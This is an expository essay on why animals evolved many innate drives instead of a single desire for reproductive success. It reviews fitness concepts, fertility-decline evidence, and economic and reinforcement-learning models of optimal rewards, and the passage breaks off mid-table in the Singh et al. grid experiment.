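# Why brains have many innate drives instead of one signal for reproductive success

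## Fitness, drives and the question of why there are many

Most animals want to eat, drink, keep warm, avoid predators, find mates and tend their young without being taught to. Biologists explain such behaviour by natural selection. Animals whose inherited traits led them to leave more descendants passed those traits on, and the traits became common. Selection therefore favours one outcome, the spread of genes into later generations. Yet brains seem to rely on many separate likes and dislikes, such as sweetness, warmth, pain, the smell of a mate and the company of familiar animals. Economists, biologists, neuroscientists and lately AI researchers have asked why animals did not evolve a single desire for the outcome that selection favours.

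### The terms, applied to a rat

A wild female rat's *fitness* is the expected contribution of copies of her genes to later generations. Because it is an expected value, luck doesn't change it. If a hawk happens to kill one of two identical sisters, she was no less fit than the other. Each of the rat's pups carries copies of about half her genes, and each grandpup about a quarter. Her sisters also carry many of the same genes, so helping a sister's litter adds to her fitness too. Biologists use the term *inclusive fitness* to stress that relatives count. It explains some otherwise baffling traits, such as the honeybee worker's barbed sting, which kills her when it tears loose. The psychologist Steven Pinker points out in *Against Nature* that the queen she defends carries copies of the genes for the barb.

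A rat has no sense organ for reproductive success. She can taste that a blackberry is sweet, and where her ancestors lived, sweet things usually contained energy, which helped them raise litters. Sweetness is a *fitness proxy*, something an organism can sense that correlated with fitness in its ancestors' environment. Her innate disposition to seek food, together with the innate signal in her brain that marks food as good, is a *drive*. She has other drives for finding warmth and escaping foxes.

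Two more terms come from reinforcement learning, the theory of learners that improve by trial and error. A *reward function* is the rule that turns events and bodily states into the reward a learner tries to increase. The rat's might give a large number for sugar on the tongue when her stomach is empty, a small number for the same sugar when it is full, and a negative number for a bite from a rival. She inherits this rule. Her *value function* she has to learn: it is her estimate of the reward to expect from a given state onwards. The gap in the hedge gives her no reward at all, but after a few evenings it has a high value for her, because the berries are behind it. If *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on are the rewards that follow a state *s*, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less, then

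*V*(*s*) = the expected total of *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Much of the argument about drives concerns which things the reward function must include and which an animal could leave to the value function.

### What selection favours and what the animal wants

Natural selection acted on the rat's ancestors and doesn't direct what she does now. Tooby and Cosmides, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, argue from this point in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990). An animal's genes are fixed at conception, and the selection that shaped them could not respond to conditions the animal had yet to meet. If the rat's behavior helps her fitness now, that is because her inherited mechanisms helped in the past and present conditions resemble past ones in the respects that matter. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that organisms are "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers", a phrase repeated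 in Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays.

They also explain how people come to hold the opposite view. Evolution involves feedback, which looks like the pursuit of a goal, and some mechanisms in brains really do pursue goals. People can easily confuse the two and conclude that because selection favours fitness, animals must be pursuing it. Pinker's example is a bird that mates outside its pair. The bird is trying to have sex, but a biologist may be tempted to write that it is trying to make more chicks.

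Not every biologist accepted this. Robin Dunbar, one of the writers Tooby and Cosmides argue against, traced the variety of animal societies in 1988 to a single deep rule, something like "maximise the number of offspring you rear". One could also grant Tooby and Cosmides nearly everything and still call animals fitness-maximisers, since a chess program maximises its chances of winning by executing instructions. In a stable environment, describing animals as maximising fitness predicts almost the same behaviour as describing them as executing adaptations. The maximising description has therefore served field biologists well, and Tooby and Cosmides themselves allow it as a heuristic. The predictions differ when the environment changes faster than the genes can. An animal that pursued fitness would adjust its wants to the new conditions, whereas an animal that executes adaptations would go on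 wanting the old things.

### Sugar, contraception and small families

Most of the evidence comes from humans, because they have changed their own environment more than any other animal has. Cheap sugar is the simplest case. Pinker writes that when lean years were never far off, nobody could get too much sweet, salty or fatty food; now sugar is always at hand, and the taste for it is as strong as ever. Ignorance about diet can't be the whole explanation, because people who know exactly what sugar does to them still want it, and rats will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories.

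Contraception is better evidence, because the people who use it know what it does. According to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Family planning/contraception methods* (2025), 874 million of the world's 1.9 billion women aged 15 to 49 used modern contraceptives in 2021. They and their partners keep the pleasure of sex while preventing the pregnancies that made it useful to their ancestors' genes. Still, contraception alone doesn't prove that anyone is giving up fitness, because parents might use it to space births, or to have fewer children and raise them better, and end up with more descendants in the long run.

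Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues (2023), in *The economics of fertility*, report that before industrialisation women in most countries had five or more children on average, and that the number fell in one country after another as incomes grew. In 1970 nearly all countries with an income per head under $1,000 (in 2010 prices) had more than five births per woman, and most of those above $20,000 had fewer than three. If people wanted descendants above all, they should have had more as they grew richer.

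Doepke and colleagues report, however, that the link between income and family size is now largely flat within many rich countries and has turned positive across rich countries. The decline in fertility has also spread well beyond the rich. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the global rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), think humanity is now probably below replacement, the rate needed for each generation to replace itself. They find the fall concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. So the safer claim is that prosperity does not raise fertility as a desire for descendants would predict.

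Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested whether having fewer children leads to more descendants in later generations. They studied 13,672 people born in a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and all their registered descendants up to 2009. To estimate each person's fitness, they took every living descendant's expected number of further children, multiplied it by the share of genes in common (0.5 for a child, 0.25 for a grandchild, 0.125 for a great-grandchild) and added up the results. People who grew up in small families had better school marks, went to university more often and earned more, and some of the advantage reached their grandchildren, but it did not lead to more descendants. Estimated fitness rose almost in a straight line with the number of children a person had, with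 no sign of levelling off even in the largest families, while the average person in the study had 1.7 children.

This is one cohort in one country with a generous welfare state, but Colleran's review of the evolutionary literature, *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016), also found no evidence that low-fertility families recover the loss in later generations.

We know less about what people pursue instead. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan, whose account Goodman and colleagues test, proposes that humans strive for wealth and status because these used to predict how many of their children would survive and have children in turn. Status would then be a fitness proxy, much as sweetness is. Wealth and status have often gone with more children in small-scale societies, which gives him some support, although the survey of earlier studies in *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility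 in 64 low- and middle-income countries* includes many exceptions. Colleran sets out other possible explanations for falling birth rates, including the habit of copying prestigious people who have few children. She adds that hardly anyone has worked out in theory how a mismatch between old drives and new conditions would produce the decline. Modern contraceptives cannot have started it, since birth rates in Europe were already falling fast around 1900, six decades before the pill. The fertility data are strong evidence against the idea that people maximise fitness, but much weaker evidence for any particular list of drives.

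### Why make eating an end in itself?

Animals don't pursue fitness itself, and this still needs an explanation. A rat must have food, warmth and safety to breed, but that doesn't explain why she has a drive for each. A perfectly rational rat who cared only about descendants would eat, keep warm and run from foxes anyway, because otherwise she would leave none. Similarly, a chess player who cares only about winning will guard the queen without being fond of it. The rat's reward function could have a single term, for descendants, and her value function would put a high value on food, warmth and safety.

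A rat's need for food explains why she eats, but not why food is rewarding in itself. That reward has a drawback, since she will keep drinking saccharin even when it does her litters no good. An ideal rat, motivated only by reproductive success, would stop drinking it. She would never do worse than the real rat, and she would do better in a changed environment. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, ask the question in economic terms: if offspring are the final good and food and sex only intermediate ones, why wouldn't evolution have given us only a taste for offspring? Any answer has to identify something the ideal rat has that real rats lack, or some limit on what evolution can build.

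Even if fitness makes a poor reward, it doesn't follow that there should be many rewards. A brain unable to track its descendants might still have just one drive, for instance towards good general bodily condition.

### Three things "many drives" can mean

The phrase covers three different arrangements, and an argument for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The most modest version of having many drives is a reward function with many terms that add up to one number. For example, it might add an amount for food and an amount for water, then subtract an amount for pain. The rat has a single learner, which learns one value function from the total.

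Alternatively, the rat could keep the rewards separate and learn a value function for each. Modellers call each pair of reward and value function a *subagent*. Suppose the left arm of a maze is worth 4 in food and 1 in water, and the right arm 1 in food and 3 in water. The totals are 5 for left and 4 for right, so a rat with one value function and a rat with two will both turn left. If both rats then become thirsty, so that water counts three times as much, the rat with two value functions can immediately recalculate the totals as 7 for left and 10 for right, and turn right. The other rat has stored only the original totals, so it can't work out which arm has more water. It could learn to choose differently when thirsty, but it would have to run the maze thirsty first.

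Finally, "many drives" can mean several controllers competing for one body. One circuit moves a rat towards food and another makes it freeze when it smells a fox, and it can't do both at once. These controllers could be fixed reflexes, with no learning or reward, but they need some way to settle conflicts. That could be a *common currency*, a single scale on which the brain weighs hunger against fear, or a rule that lets one controller shut out the rest.

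Writers on evolution often fail to distinguish between different arrangements of drives. Pinker describes the components of the mind as "distinct circuits, modules, organs, or even little agents", as though the choice of word hardly mattered. Finding a separate hunger circuit would not show which of the three arrangements the brain uses, because the circuit might contribute one term to a common sum, train its own value function, or control the legs directly.

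Researchers give four kinds of explanation for why animals have many drives, and these explanations don't all support the same arrangement. First, a single rat cannot find out in one lifetime which diet is best for raising litters, but selection over many generations can build the answer into her tastes. A reward with many terms is enough for that. Second, births are rare and come weeks after the meals that made them possible. If births were her only reward, she would find it nearly impossible to work out which earlier actions caused them, a problem called credit assignment. Extra terms in one sum would help here too. Third, drives can evolve more easily if different genes and circuits serve them, because a mutation can then alter one drive without spoiling the others. This is a reason for separate parts in the brain but not, by itself, for separate value functions. Fourth, hunger, thirst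 and fear rise and fall at different times and call for incompatible actions, so an animal may do better with several value functions or several controllers than with one blended total.

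## What evolution knows and the animal does not: two economic models

Two economic models show in detail how inherited tastes can make up for what an animal cannot find out for itself. In economics, *utility* is the quantity an agent tries to maximize when it chooses, and an innate utility function does the same job as a reward function. Both models assume a common currency, and the question is what should count toward it.

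### Accepting or rejecting a meal

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, study an agent who makes a single decision. Suppose a rat finds an unfamiliar berry. She will breed with probability *p* if she eats it and *q* if she leaves it. Eating is better for her fitness whenever the true difference, Δ = *p* − *q*, is positive. She knows neither probability, but she has a clue about each, perhaps the berry's smell and how scarce food has been lately. Her brain turns each clue into an estimate. Her estimate of *p* minus her estimate of *q* is δ, the advantage she believes eating has.

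She inherits two rewards. One is for breeding, and its size can be set at 1, because only relative sizes affect her choices. The other, *y*, is for the act of eating, whatever comes of it. If she eats, she expects her estimate of *p* plus *y*. If she leaves the berry, she expects her estimate of *q*. Eating looks better to her when

(estimate of *p*) + *y* > (estimate of *q*), which is the same as *y* + δ > 0.

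A rat with *y* = 0 eats only when she believes that eating will help her breed. With a positive *y*, she also eats some berries that she believes will slightly reduce her chances of breeding.

The best value of *y* depends on the borderline cases, where δ = −*y* and she could go either way. If eating would on average do her good in those cases, a slightly larger *y* would improve her choices. If it would do her harm, a smaller one would. So *y* is at its best when the true advantage in borderline cases averages zero, or in symbols E{Δ | δ = −*y*} = 0. (The argument assumes that the true advantage never tends to fall as her estimate rises.)

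So *y* = 0 is best only if the berries that look like a toss-up to her really are a toss-up on average. A rat who interprets her clues flawlessly always meets this condition. One who misinterprets them could also meet it if her errors happened to cancel out at exactly that point, but Samuelson and Swinkels show that almost any change in her circumstances would stop them from cancelling out.

In one of their examples, leaving a berry always gives a rat a one-in-three chance of breeding. Eating it gives her a chance anywhere from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and she perceives that chance exactly. Her clue about leaving is random, also between 0 and 1, but she trusts it just as much. With no taste for the berry (*y* = 0), she breeds half the time, no better than if she ate every berry. The best taste, *y* = 1/3, raises her success to about 52%. If she knew that her clue about leaving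 was worthless, she would eat whenever her chance from eating exceeded one third, and would succeed about 56% of the time. The taste therefore recovers somewhat less than half of the success she loses through bad information.

In the model, when *y* = 0, selection cannot remove any of her mistakes by changing how she estimates probabilities. She has to convert every clue into a probability by the same rule, and a higher clue must give a higher estimate. She will therefore eat exactly when the first clue is higher than the second, whatever the rule.

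The model's result depends mainly on this restriction. An animal with a separate, correct rule for each kind of clue would need no taste for eating. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule is unrealistic, and defend it as a simple way to model brains that process information more coarsely than the world requires. They argue that tastes are much easier to inherit than knowledge. If some animals like carrots a little more than others do, selection will favour those whose liking works out best, however complicated the link between carrots and healthy young. To give an animal built-in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body, selection would have to get far more details right by trial and error. The basic grammar of a language, some of which people seem to be born with, fits into a couple of dozen pages, whereas even a summary of our present knowledge of nutrition would fill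 thousands. An animal could not learn these facts in time either, because even several generations of plenty give little evidence about whether next year will bring a famine.

### Rewards for what the animal misjudges

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a reward for an act has to cover only the part of the act's value that the animal fails to see for itself. The pleasure of a food therefore measures only that part of the food's contribution to fitness. Courtship matters a great deal to leaving descendants, but someone who enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate taste for courtship. Samuelson and Swinkels infer from our taste for sex that people are better at working out how to get it than at calculating its benefits.

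Misjudgments also matter only when they affect a choice. Suppose the true advantage of eating a berry averages 0.1 plus half the rat's estimate. When she estimates 0.6, the true advantage averages 0.4, so she is too optimistic about good-looking berries. If most berries look good to her, she is too optimistic on average. Selection would not favor a distaste for berries to correct this, because the good-looking ones are worth eating anyway and her optimism about them does no harm. Her estimates lead her to the wrong choice only for some berries she thinks slightly harmful. One that she rates at −0.1 is really worth 0.05 on average, so she ought to eat it. The true average reaches zero when her estimate is −0.2, so the best taste is *y* = 0.2. In general, if the true advantage averages *a* + *b*δ, with *a* and *b* both positive, the best taste is *a*/*b*.

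The formula also applies to urges that people can hardly resist. *b* measures how closely an animal's estimate tracks the truth, and as it shrinks, *a*/*b* grows until the reward overrides almost any belief. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as an example. People can hold their eyes open for a few seconds but not much longer, and it is hard to imagine an ancestor having reliable information that not blinking was a good idea.

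They apply similar reasoning to fear. Many people fear snakes even after hearing that a swamp has none, yet few fear mushrooms, although both can kill. In an invented example, crossing a snake-infested swamp kills one person in a thousand and the rest notice nothing. A poisonous mushroom is twice as deadly, killing two in a thousand, but it makes everyone else ill, so survivors learn their mistake at once. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe will keep crossing it, and has a nearly two-in-three chance of dying within a thousand crossings. Selection should therefore produce stubborn fear of dangers that animals would otherwise underestimate until it was too late. No experiment supports this argument, but it explains why fears need not match the size of the danger.

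### Utility that depends on what one turns down

A single taste for meat has to guide very different decisions. A hunter deciding whether to set out may know a good deal about this season's game and the valley's predators. Someone deciding whether to eat a cooked steak may reason that food is plentiful and the steak is unnecessary. That reasoning was much less reliable for our ancestors, because famine could follow years of plenty. The best reward for eating will usually differ between these two decisions.

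In an example from Samuelson and Swinkels, going without meat gives an even chance of success, though the agent's clue about this is again noise. Meat raises the chance to 9/16 on average, whether it is at hand or still has to be hunted, and the agent perceives its value exactly. The value of a hunt ranges from 1/8 to 1, while the value of meat at hand ranges only from 3/8 to 3/4. A hunt that looks like a bad idea is therefore quite likely to be one, whereas when meat at hand looks like a bad idea, the noisy clue is more often the reason. The best push towards eating is 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8 for the meat at hand.

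A single fixed value for steak cannot make it more attractive when one is within reach. But the sight and smell of a grilling steak can trigger a separate feeling, so selection can set the pleasure of steak at 1/8 and add a penalty of 1/4 for leaving a steak that is right there. Utility then depends on the options the agent turned down as well as the one it took.

An agent built like this feels worse with an uneaten steak in front of it than with no steak at all. Many people feel the same way about a bowl of cashews, and would rather put it back in the pantry than sit and resist it. Someone certain of keeping to a diet may still avoid a steakhouse. In this model, temptation serves to overrule beliefs in the situations where beliefs were least reliable, so people would have had such conflicts in the ancestral environment too. The usual evolutionary explanation instead attributes them to a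 mismatch between old tastes and modern abundance.

An animal therefore needs rewards for more things than those that matter to its fitness. A steak has the same nutritional value on the grill as in the freezer, but Samuelson and Swinkels think selection used the difference because it was a good sign of how far to trust the agent's judgment. They support this with introspection and earlier psychological work on tempting alternatives, but did not test it against rival explanations.

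### Adding inherited information to local information

Unlike the rat in the first model, which reasons badly, the animal in Rayo and Robson's *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012) reasons perfectly but lacks some information. Its fitness depends on its action, *x*, and on a state of the world, σ, that it cannot observe directly. Two signals carry information about σ. The first, *s*, represents facts that have stayed the same over evolutionary time, such as the value of fatty food as a source of energy. The second, *t*, represents local facts that the animal can observe, such as the position and strength of its prey. Rayo and Robson represent selection, a long process of trial and error, as a player called Nature, who sees *s* and chooses the animal's utility function. The animal then sees *t* and acts.

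Their simplest example can be solved by hand. In this paper *y* means fitness itself, unlike the *y* of Samuelson and Swinkels, and it falls off with the square of the distance between the action and the state:

*y* = −(*x* − σ)².

Both signals scatter around σ, though one may scatter more tightly than the other. A signal's precision is 1 divided by its variance, and λ is the precision of *s* as a share of the two signals' total precision. If λ is 0.8, the inherited signal, *s*, is four times as precise as the animal's own, *t*. The best action given both signals is their weighted average, λ*s* + (1 − λ)*t*. An animal that has only *t* and cares only about fitness will choose *x* = *t*.

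Rayo and Robson show that the animal will choose the weighted average if its utility is

*U* = *y* − [λ/(1 − λ)](*x* − *s*)².

To check this, write *k* for λ/(1 − λ). An animal that knows only *t* expects *U* to be −(*x* − *t*)² − *k*(*x* − *s*)², apart from a constant that does not depend on *x*. This is largest at *x* = (*t* + *ks*)/(1 + *k*), which simplifies to λ*s* + (1 − λ)*t*. The animal dislikes straying far from *s* without ever learning *s* as a fact, and the dislike is stronger where the inherited information is relatively more precise.

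Rayo and Robson illustrate the weights with a trek across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, where the main dangers are polar bears and rivers. A river is less dangerous than a bear on any one encounter, but hikers meet so many rivers that the total danger from them is greater. Hikers still worry more about bears. Rayo and Robson argue that this is because inherited information about large animals with fangs and claws is more precise than anything a hiker is likely to know, and there are few good reasons to approach one. There are many good reasons to cross a river, and the hiker on the bank is in the best position to judge whether to do so.

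An example with invented numbers shows what this requires of the utility function. Let *x* be the amount of trouble the hiker takes to avoid a danger. For both bears and rivers, inherited information points to 10 and the hiker's own information points to 5. The weight on inherited information, λ, is 0.8 for bears and 0.2 for rivers. The best choices are then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 for bears and 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 for rivers.

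| What the hiker cares about | Bears | Rivers | Expected fitness lost, compared with the best choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness alone | 5 | 5 | 16 + 1 = 17 |
| Fitness, plus a pull towards 10 with weight 1 for both | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5 |
| Fitness, plus a pull towards 10 with weight 4 for bears and 0.25 for rivers | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The hiker who cares only about fitness treats bears and rivers alike, because the local evidence about them is the same. Adding a shared weight helps, but no single weight can give the right answers for both dangers, which are 9 and 6. That takes a separate weight for each. This argument supports many terms in one reward function, but it doesn't require separate value functions.

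Their general theorem has the same form. When an animal makes several choices at once, the best utility function can be fitness plus one extra term for each choice, and each term depends only on that choice and on *s*. The extra terms cancel the animal's incentive to move away from the right choices. In the bear example, 9 is the right choice when *t* is 5. At 9, a hiker who goes by *t* alone thinks that each unit less of trouble would add about 8 units of fitness. The extra term, −4(*x* − 10)², rises by exactly 8 per unit there, so the two rates balance and the hiker stays at 9. For the choice 9.4, which is right when *t* is 7, both rates are 4.8. The theorem gives terms that balance in this way at every point.

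The theorem assumes that a higher σ makes it worthwhile to do more of every action, and that doing more of one thing never reduces the benefit of doing more of another. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with an animal's life, in which an hour spent looking for food is an hour away from a warm nest. The theorem also has only one unknown state, so it does not cover the example with two dangers. That example works because the two dangers are independent and their effects on fitness add up.

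The trek is weak evidence because bears are more dangerous than rivers per encounter, so hikers would also fear bears more if their fear tracked only the danger of each encounter. To tell the two explanations apart, a test would have to compare dangers that are equally deadly per encounter but differ in how much an individual can usefully learn about them.

Rayo and Robson also extend the model to animals that watch each other. The first animal's choice reflects inherited information, and the more precise that information is, the more closely the second should copy the first. They connect this with experiments by Cook and Mineka, who found that rhesus monkeys readily learn to fear snakes by watching a frightened monkey, but are much harder to teach to fear flowers this way. The model fits this difference, but it fits less well with monkeys' lack of an inborn fear of snakes, since an animal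 with precise inherited information about snakes should avoid them without an example to copy.

### What the models leave open

If the animal knew *s* as well as *t*, the best utility function in Rayo and Robson's model would be *U* = *y*, which values only descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels likewise find that an agent who fully understands how the world works does strictly better with a desire for descendants alone than with one that also puts weight on eating and sex. The ideal rat, who eats only for the sake of her litters, differs from real rats in knowing what food does for litters. In both models, drives make up for ignorance, and an animal or artificial agent who lacked that ignorance would do better without them.

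Rayo and Robson also consider an animal that selection has wired to be rewarded for exactly the right action in every possible circumstance, so that it never has to reason. They reject this design because the list of circumstances would be immense and because an animal that can draw inferences would probably be more efficient. But the design gives equally good results within their model, and they concede that evolution's actual method may be "harmless phylogenetic happenstance". The theorem therefore shows that extra reward terms are enough to produce the best behaviour, but not that selection had to use them.

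Both models calculate where selection should end up without simulating a population that evolves. Rayo and Robson assume that Nature chooses the best utility function. Samuelson and Swinkels do point out that in their model success rises steadily to a single peak as *y* changes, so selection could reach the peak through small mutations that make an animal like steak slightly more or slightly less. Both models also leave out the resources an extra reward term would use. In the Baffin example, a danger with a λ of 0.01 would get its own term too, for a negligible gain. A real brain has to grow and run whatever circuits it uses, so the models can't be used to work out how many drives an animal should have.

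The most direct criticism is Korb and Brumley's *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?* (2015). They accept that rewards fill the gap between an animal's estimate of an act's value and its true value, but they reject a further claim they find in both papers, that how much animals like an act is unrelated to how much it helps their fitness. An animal might systematically underrate good acts and overrate bad ones, and the gaps would then make it like the good ones and dislike the bad ones, as common sense expects. They also conjecture that simple feelings guided behaviour before any brain could make predictions, in which case pleasure must have accompanied useful acts from the start.

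This is unfair to Samuelson and Swinkels, who write that an option with a large expected value will tend to carry a large utility. It is fairer to Rayo and Robson (2013), a later version of the other paper, whose abstract, revised in 2014, states that an evolved preference is determined by the individual's "degree of ignorance" about an outcome's significance. Robson's abstract for a May 2014 talk, in the Tinbergen Institute's *CREED Seminars Amsterdam* (2014), is more careful and says the preference depends on both the significance and the ignorance. The formula supports the talk's wording. If avoiding bears became ten times as important to fitness and the signals stayed equally precise, the extra term for bears would have to be ten times as large.

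Korb and Brumley also built a simulation in which agents on a grid of 41 by 41 cells chose between two acts by the rule *y* + δ > 0. Agents reproduced with a fixed probability that depended on the act, and passed on their *y* with small mutations. Liking for the first act correlated positively with number of offspring when agents underrated the act, negatively when they overrated it, and not at all when they judged it correctly. So liking and fitness are not always unrelated, but the correlations were tiny, at about 0.012 in one direction and 0.013 in the other. The simulation also left out the problem that the original model addresses, because each act's chance of success stayed the same throughout a run. Samuelson and Swinkels had set that case aside as trivial, since selection then need only reward the better act.

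Two of Korb and Brumley's other objections are weaker. They complain that the models count only an animal's own offspring and ignore its relatives, but one could read "success" or *y* as inclusive fitness without changing the algebra. They also think it absurd to base predictions on immediate perception, with no role for memory. But the signals in Samuelson and Swinkels's model can include what the animal remembers, such as whether game has been plentiful. The model does not allow remembered and perceived clues to have different weights.

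The terms in these utility functions may not correspond to anything in a brain. Rayo and Robson note that their way of splitting utility into fitness and extra terms is not the only one. Because fitness depends on the action and the state, utility could be written as a function of those two alone, with no separate fitness term, and the animal would make the same choices. The theorem therefore describes behaviour without specifying how the brain produces it. Robson and Robalino take a stronger view, based on work by Robson and Samuelson, that utility is measurable neural activity which causes choices, and perhaps also pleasure. According to the publisher's description, *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (2026), by Robson and Samuelson, examines the neuroscientific evidence for this. It also models how a preference spreads when the people who hold it multiply faster than others,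 a step the two earlier papers skip.

The animal in Rayo and Robson's model also still wants fitness itself. A rat with their utility function would care about descendants as well as food, and would trade one against the other. People might conceivably be like this, but rats presumably are not. Deleting fitness from the formula would not solve the problem, because the animal's local information affects its choice only through its beliefs about fitness. As λ approaches 1, the fitness term stops counting and the animal chooses *s* whatever it sees, whereas real rats use their eyes to find food.

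Suppose bears became much less dangerous, so that 5 was the right amount of trouble, and the hiker's own information correctly pointed to 5. By the same formula, the hiker would still choose 9, because the pull towards 10 is inherited. Rayo and Robson accept that their mechanism may no longer be the best one in modern conditions, and mention contraception in particular. The later version of their paper applies the model to the fall in birth rates that came with rising incomes.

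Robson and Robalino's 2025 restatement divides the information differently, so the animal wants food rather than descendants. Their forager chooses which foods to look for and where. How fast she produces offspring depends on how much of each food she eats, and this relationship has held for many generations. Her chances of finding each food in each place change too quickly for selection to keep up, but she can observe them. She does best if she inherits the relationship between diet and offspring as her utility function, so that she values each diet by the offspring it would produce, and works out for herself where to forage and how to divide her time. Her utility function includes every food that affects breeding, but it need not be a simple sum, since the value of another berry may depend on how much protein she has already eaten.

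Robson and Robalino argue that if she ignored taste and tried to find out from her own litters which diet works best, she would have too few births to learn from. The argument goes back to a paper Robson published in 2001.

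## Learning when births are rare: the boxes experiment

A rat whose only reward came from giving birth would face a very hard credit assignment problem. Rats give birth about three weeks after mating. By then the mother has eaten hundreds of meals, moved her nest, fought a rival and run from a fox, and she can't tell from the birth which of these actions contributed to it.

Births would be a poor teaching signal even if they came sooner. A wild rat has only a few litters in her life. Luck also plays a large part in them, since a well-fed mother may lose her pups to a cold night while a badly fed one raises hers in a warm barn. And an animal that dies young gets no signal at all. Suppose a young rat strolls past a fox's den and gets away with it. Her reward is nothing, the same as that of her sister who took the long way round. Fear could correct her that evening, but a reward for births could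 not do so for months, and by then the fox might have eaten her. (Engineers have a related difficulty when they train a language model on a single score for a long answer.)

### Too few births

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, had already made the argument, later repeated with Robalino, that one life contains too few births to learn from. A calculation shows how serious this is. Suppose that on a diet of seeds a rat has a 2% chance each day of conceiving a litter that will survive, and that with more insects she has a 3% chance. This is a big difference, worth half as many litters again. Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To meet that standard, the number of days she must spend on each diet is

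*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800.

The 1.96 comes from the error rate and the 0.84 from the 80%. The middle bracket measures how much births vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the difference she is trying to detect. She would need more than ten years on each diet, but wild rats rarely live for two years.

A rat choosing a diet needs less certainty than a statistician would, but she would still need about 345 days on each diet to have a four-in-five chance that the better one was ahead when she stopped counting.

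Suppose she has an inherited taste that scores each day's food by the chance of a litter it provides. The scores vary from day to day by about one percentage point around averages of 2% on seeds and 3% on insects. By the statisticians' standard, she now needs about 16 days on each diet. Most of the noise came from the births themselves, because a day almost always ends without a litter whether the chance is 2% or 3%.

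In the model in Robson's *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), an individual repeatedly chooses between two options that yield food with unknown odds. Like Robson and Robalino's forager, it inherits the relationship between food and offspring as its utility function. Robson shows that evolution could do no better than a simple rule of thumb that uses this function and no beliefs about probabilities. He also proves a converse, that any rule that does best whatever the odds must choose as if it contained this function.

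He compares the function to the scores in the chess computer Deep Blue. Deep Blue could not search to the end of the game, so it scored positions by the pieces left on the board and a few other features. A programmer could set such scores by analysing many complete games. A taste for fat likewise sums up how many past lives turned out. Animals can learn very well from a signal as frequent as the taste of food. Robson cites a 1978 experiment by Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor, who had great tits choose between two options with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some short-run payoff to find out which option was better, and came within 5% of the theoretical maximum.

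Robson's argument against using births as the only reward is convincing, but in his model a single inherited scale for food is enough to replace them. He also assumes a very large number of choices, which keeps the mathematics manageable but, as he admits, understates the complexity of real life.

### The best reward for a particular learner

In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used a computer to find out which rewards would serve a simple learner best. They start from a learner with a fixed way of learning, a set of environments it might be born into, and a measure of fitness. They give the learner one candidate reward function and let it live a whole life in an environment drawn at random. At the end they count its fitness, which the learner itself never sees as such. After many lives they take the average. The *optimal reward function*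 for that learner is the one with the highest average:

*r* (optimal) = the *r* that maximises E[*F*(*h*)],

where *h* is the history of a life lived with reward function *r*, *F*(*h*) is the fitness achieved in it, and E is the average over environments and over chance events within each life. A different learner in the same environments may have a different optimal reward function.

The candidates include rewards for fitness itself, so by definition the winner does at least as well as they do. The experiments show how much better the winning functions do and what they reward.

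The experiment has two nested searches. Within its life, each learner searches for a good value function, which captures facts about its own surroundings, such as where the food is. The outer search is over reward functions and captures whatever is true in all the environments.

### Two boxes on a grid

The learner lives on a 6-by-6 grid, and walls with gaps divide the grid into four rooms. Two of the four corners each contain a box, which gives six possible arrangements, and the boxes stay in place for the learner's whole life. The learner can move in four directions, open a box, or eat, but its moves sometimes fail.

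A closed box always contains food. When the learner opens a box, it is half-open for one step, then opens fully and the food escapes, so the learner has to eat on the step right after opening it. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step, which refills it. Each meal adds one to the learner's fitness and satiates it for one step; otherwise it is hungry. Meals stand in for offspring in this experiment, and Singh and colleagues remark that they could just as well have called the event procreation.

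The learner uses *Q-learning*, a standard method that stores a number for every combination of a state and an action. This number, Q, estimates the total reward to expect after taking that action in that state. After each step the learner adjusts it:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × the best Q available in the next state).

α sets how fast the learner's Q values change, and γ is 0.99. The learner usually takes the action with the highest Q, but occasionally acts at random.

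This rule passes credit back one step at a time. Suppose all the stored numbers are 0, α is 0.1, and an action brings a reward of 0.7. The Q for that action rises to 0.07. The Q for the action before it stays at 0 until the learner next takes that action, and then it rises only to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.07, or about 0.007. A rat that learned this way, with births as her only reward, would pass credit back six steps over a lifetime of six litters.

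Singh and colleagues let the reward depend on whether the learner was hungry and on the state of the two boxes, but not on the learner's location. That leaves seven possible situations, each with a reward between −1 and 1. They tested 54,000 reward functions, trying several learning rates and exploration rates for each and keeping the best result, so poor tuning alone does not explain why a fitness-based reward did worse.

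They ran the search under two conditions. In one, the learner lived for 10,000 steps and food was always available. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, a crude model of childhood, when nothing the learner did could raise its fitness. The table gives the winning rewards. "Fitness only" means the best reward function with only two values, one for having eaten and one for everything else.

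| Situation | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: fitness only | Food in second half: best | Food in second half: fitness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
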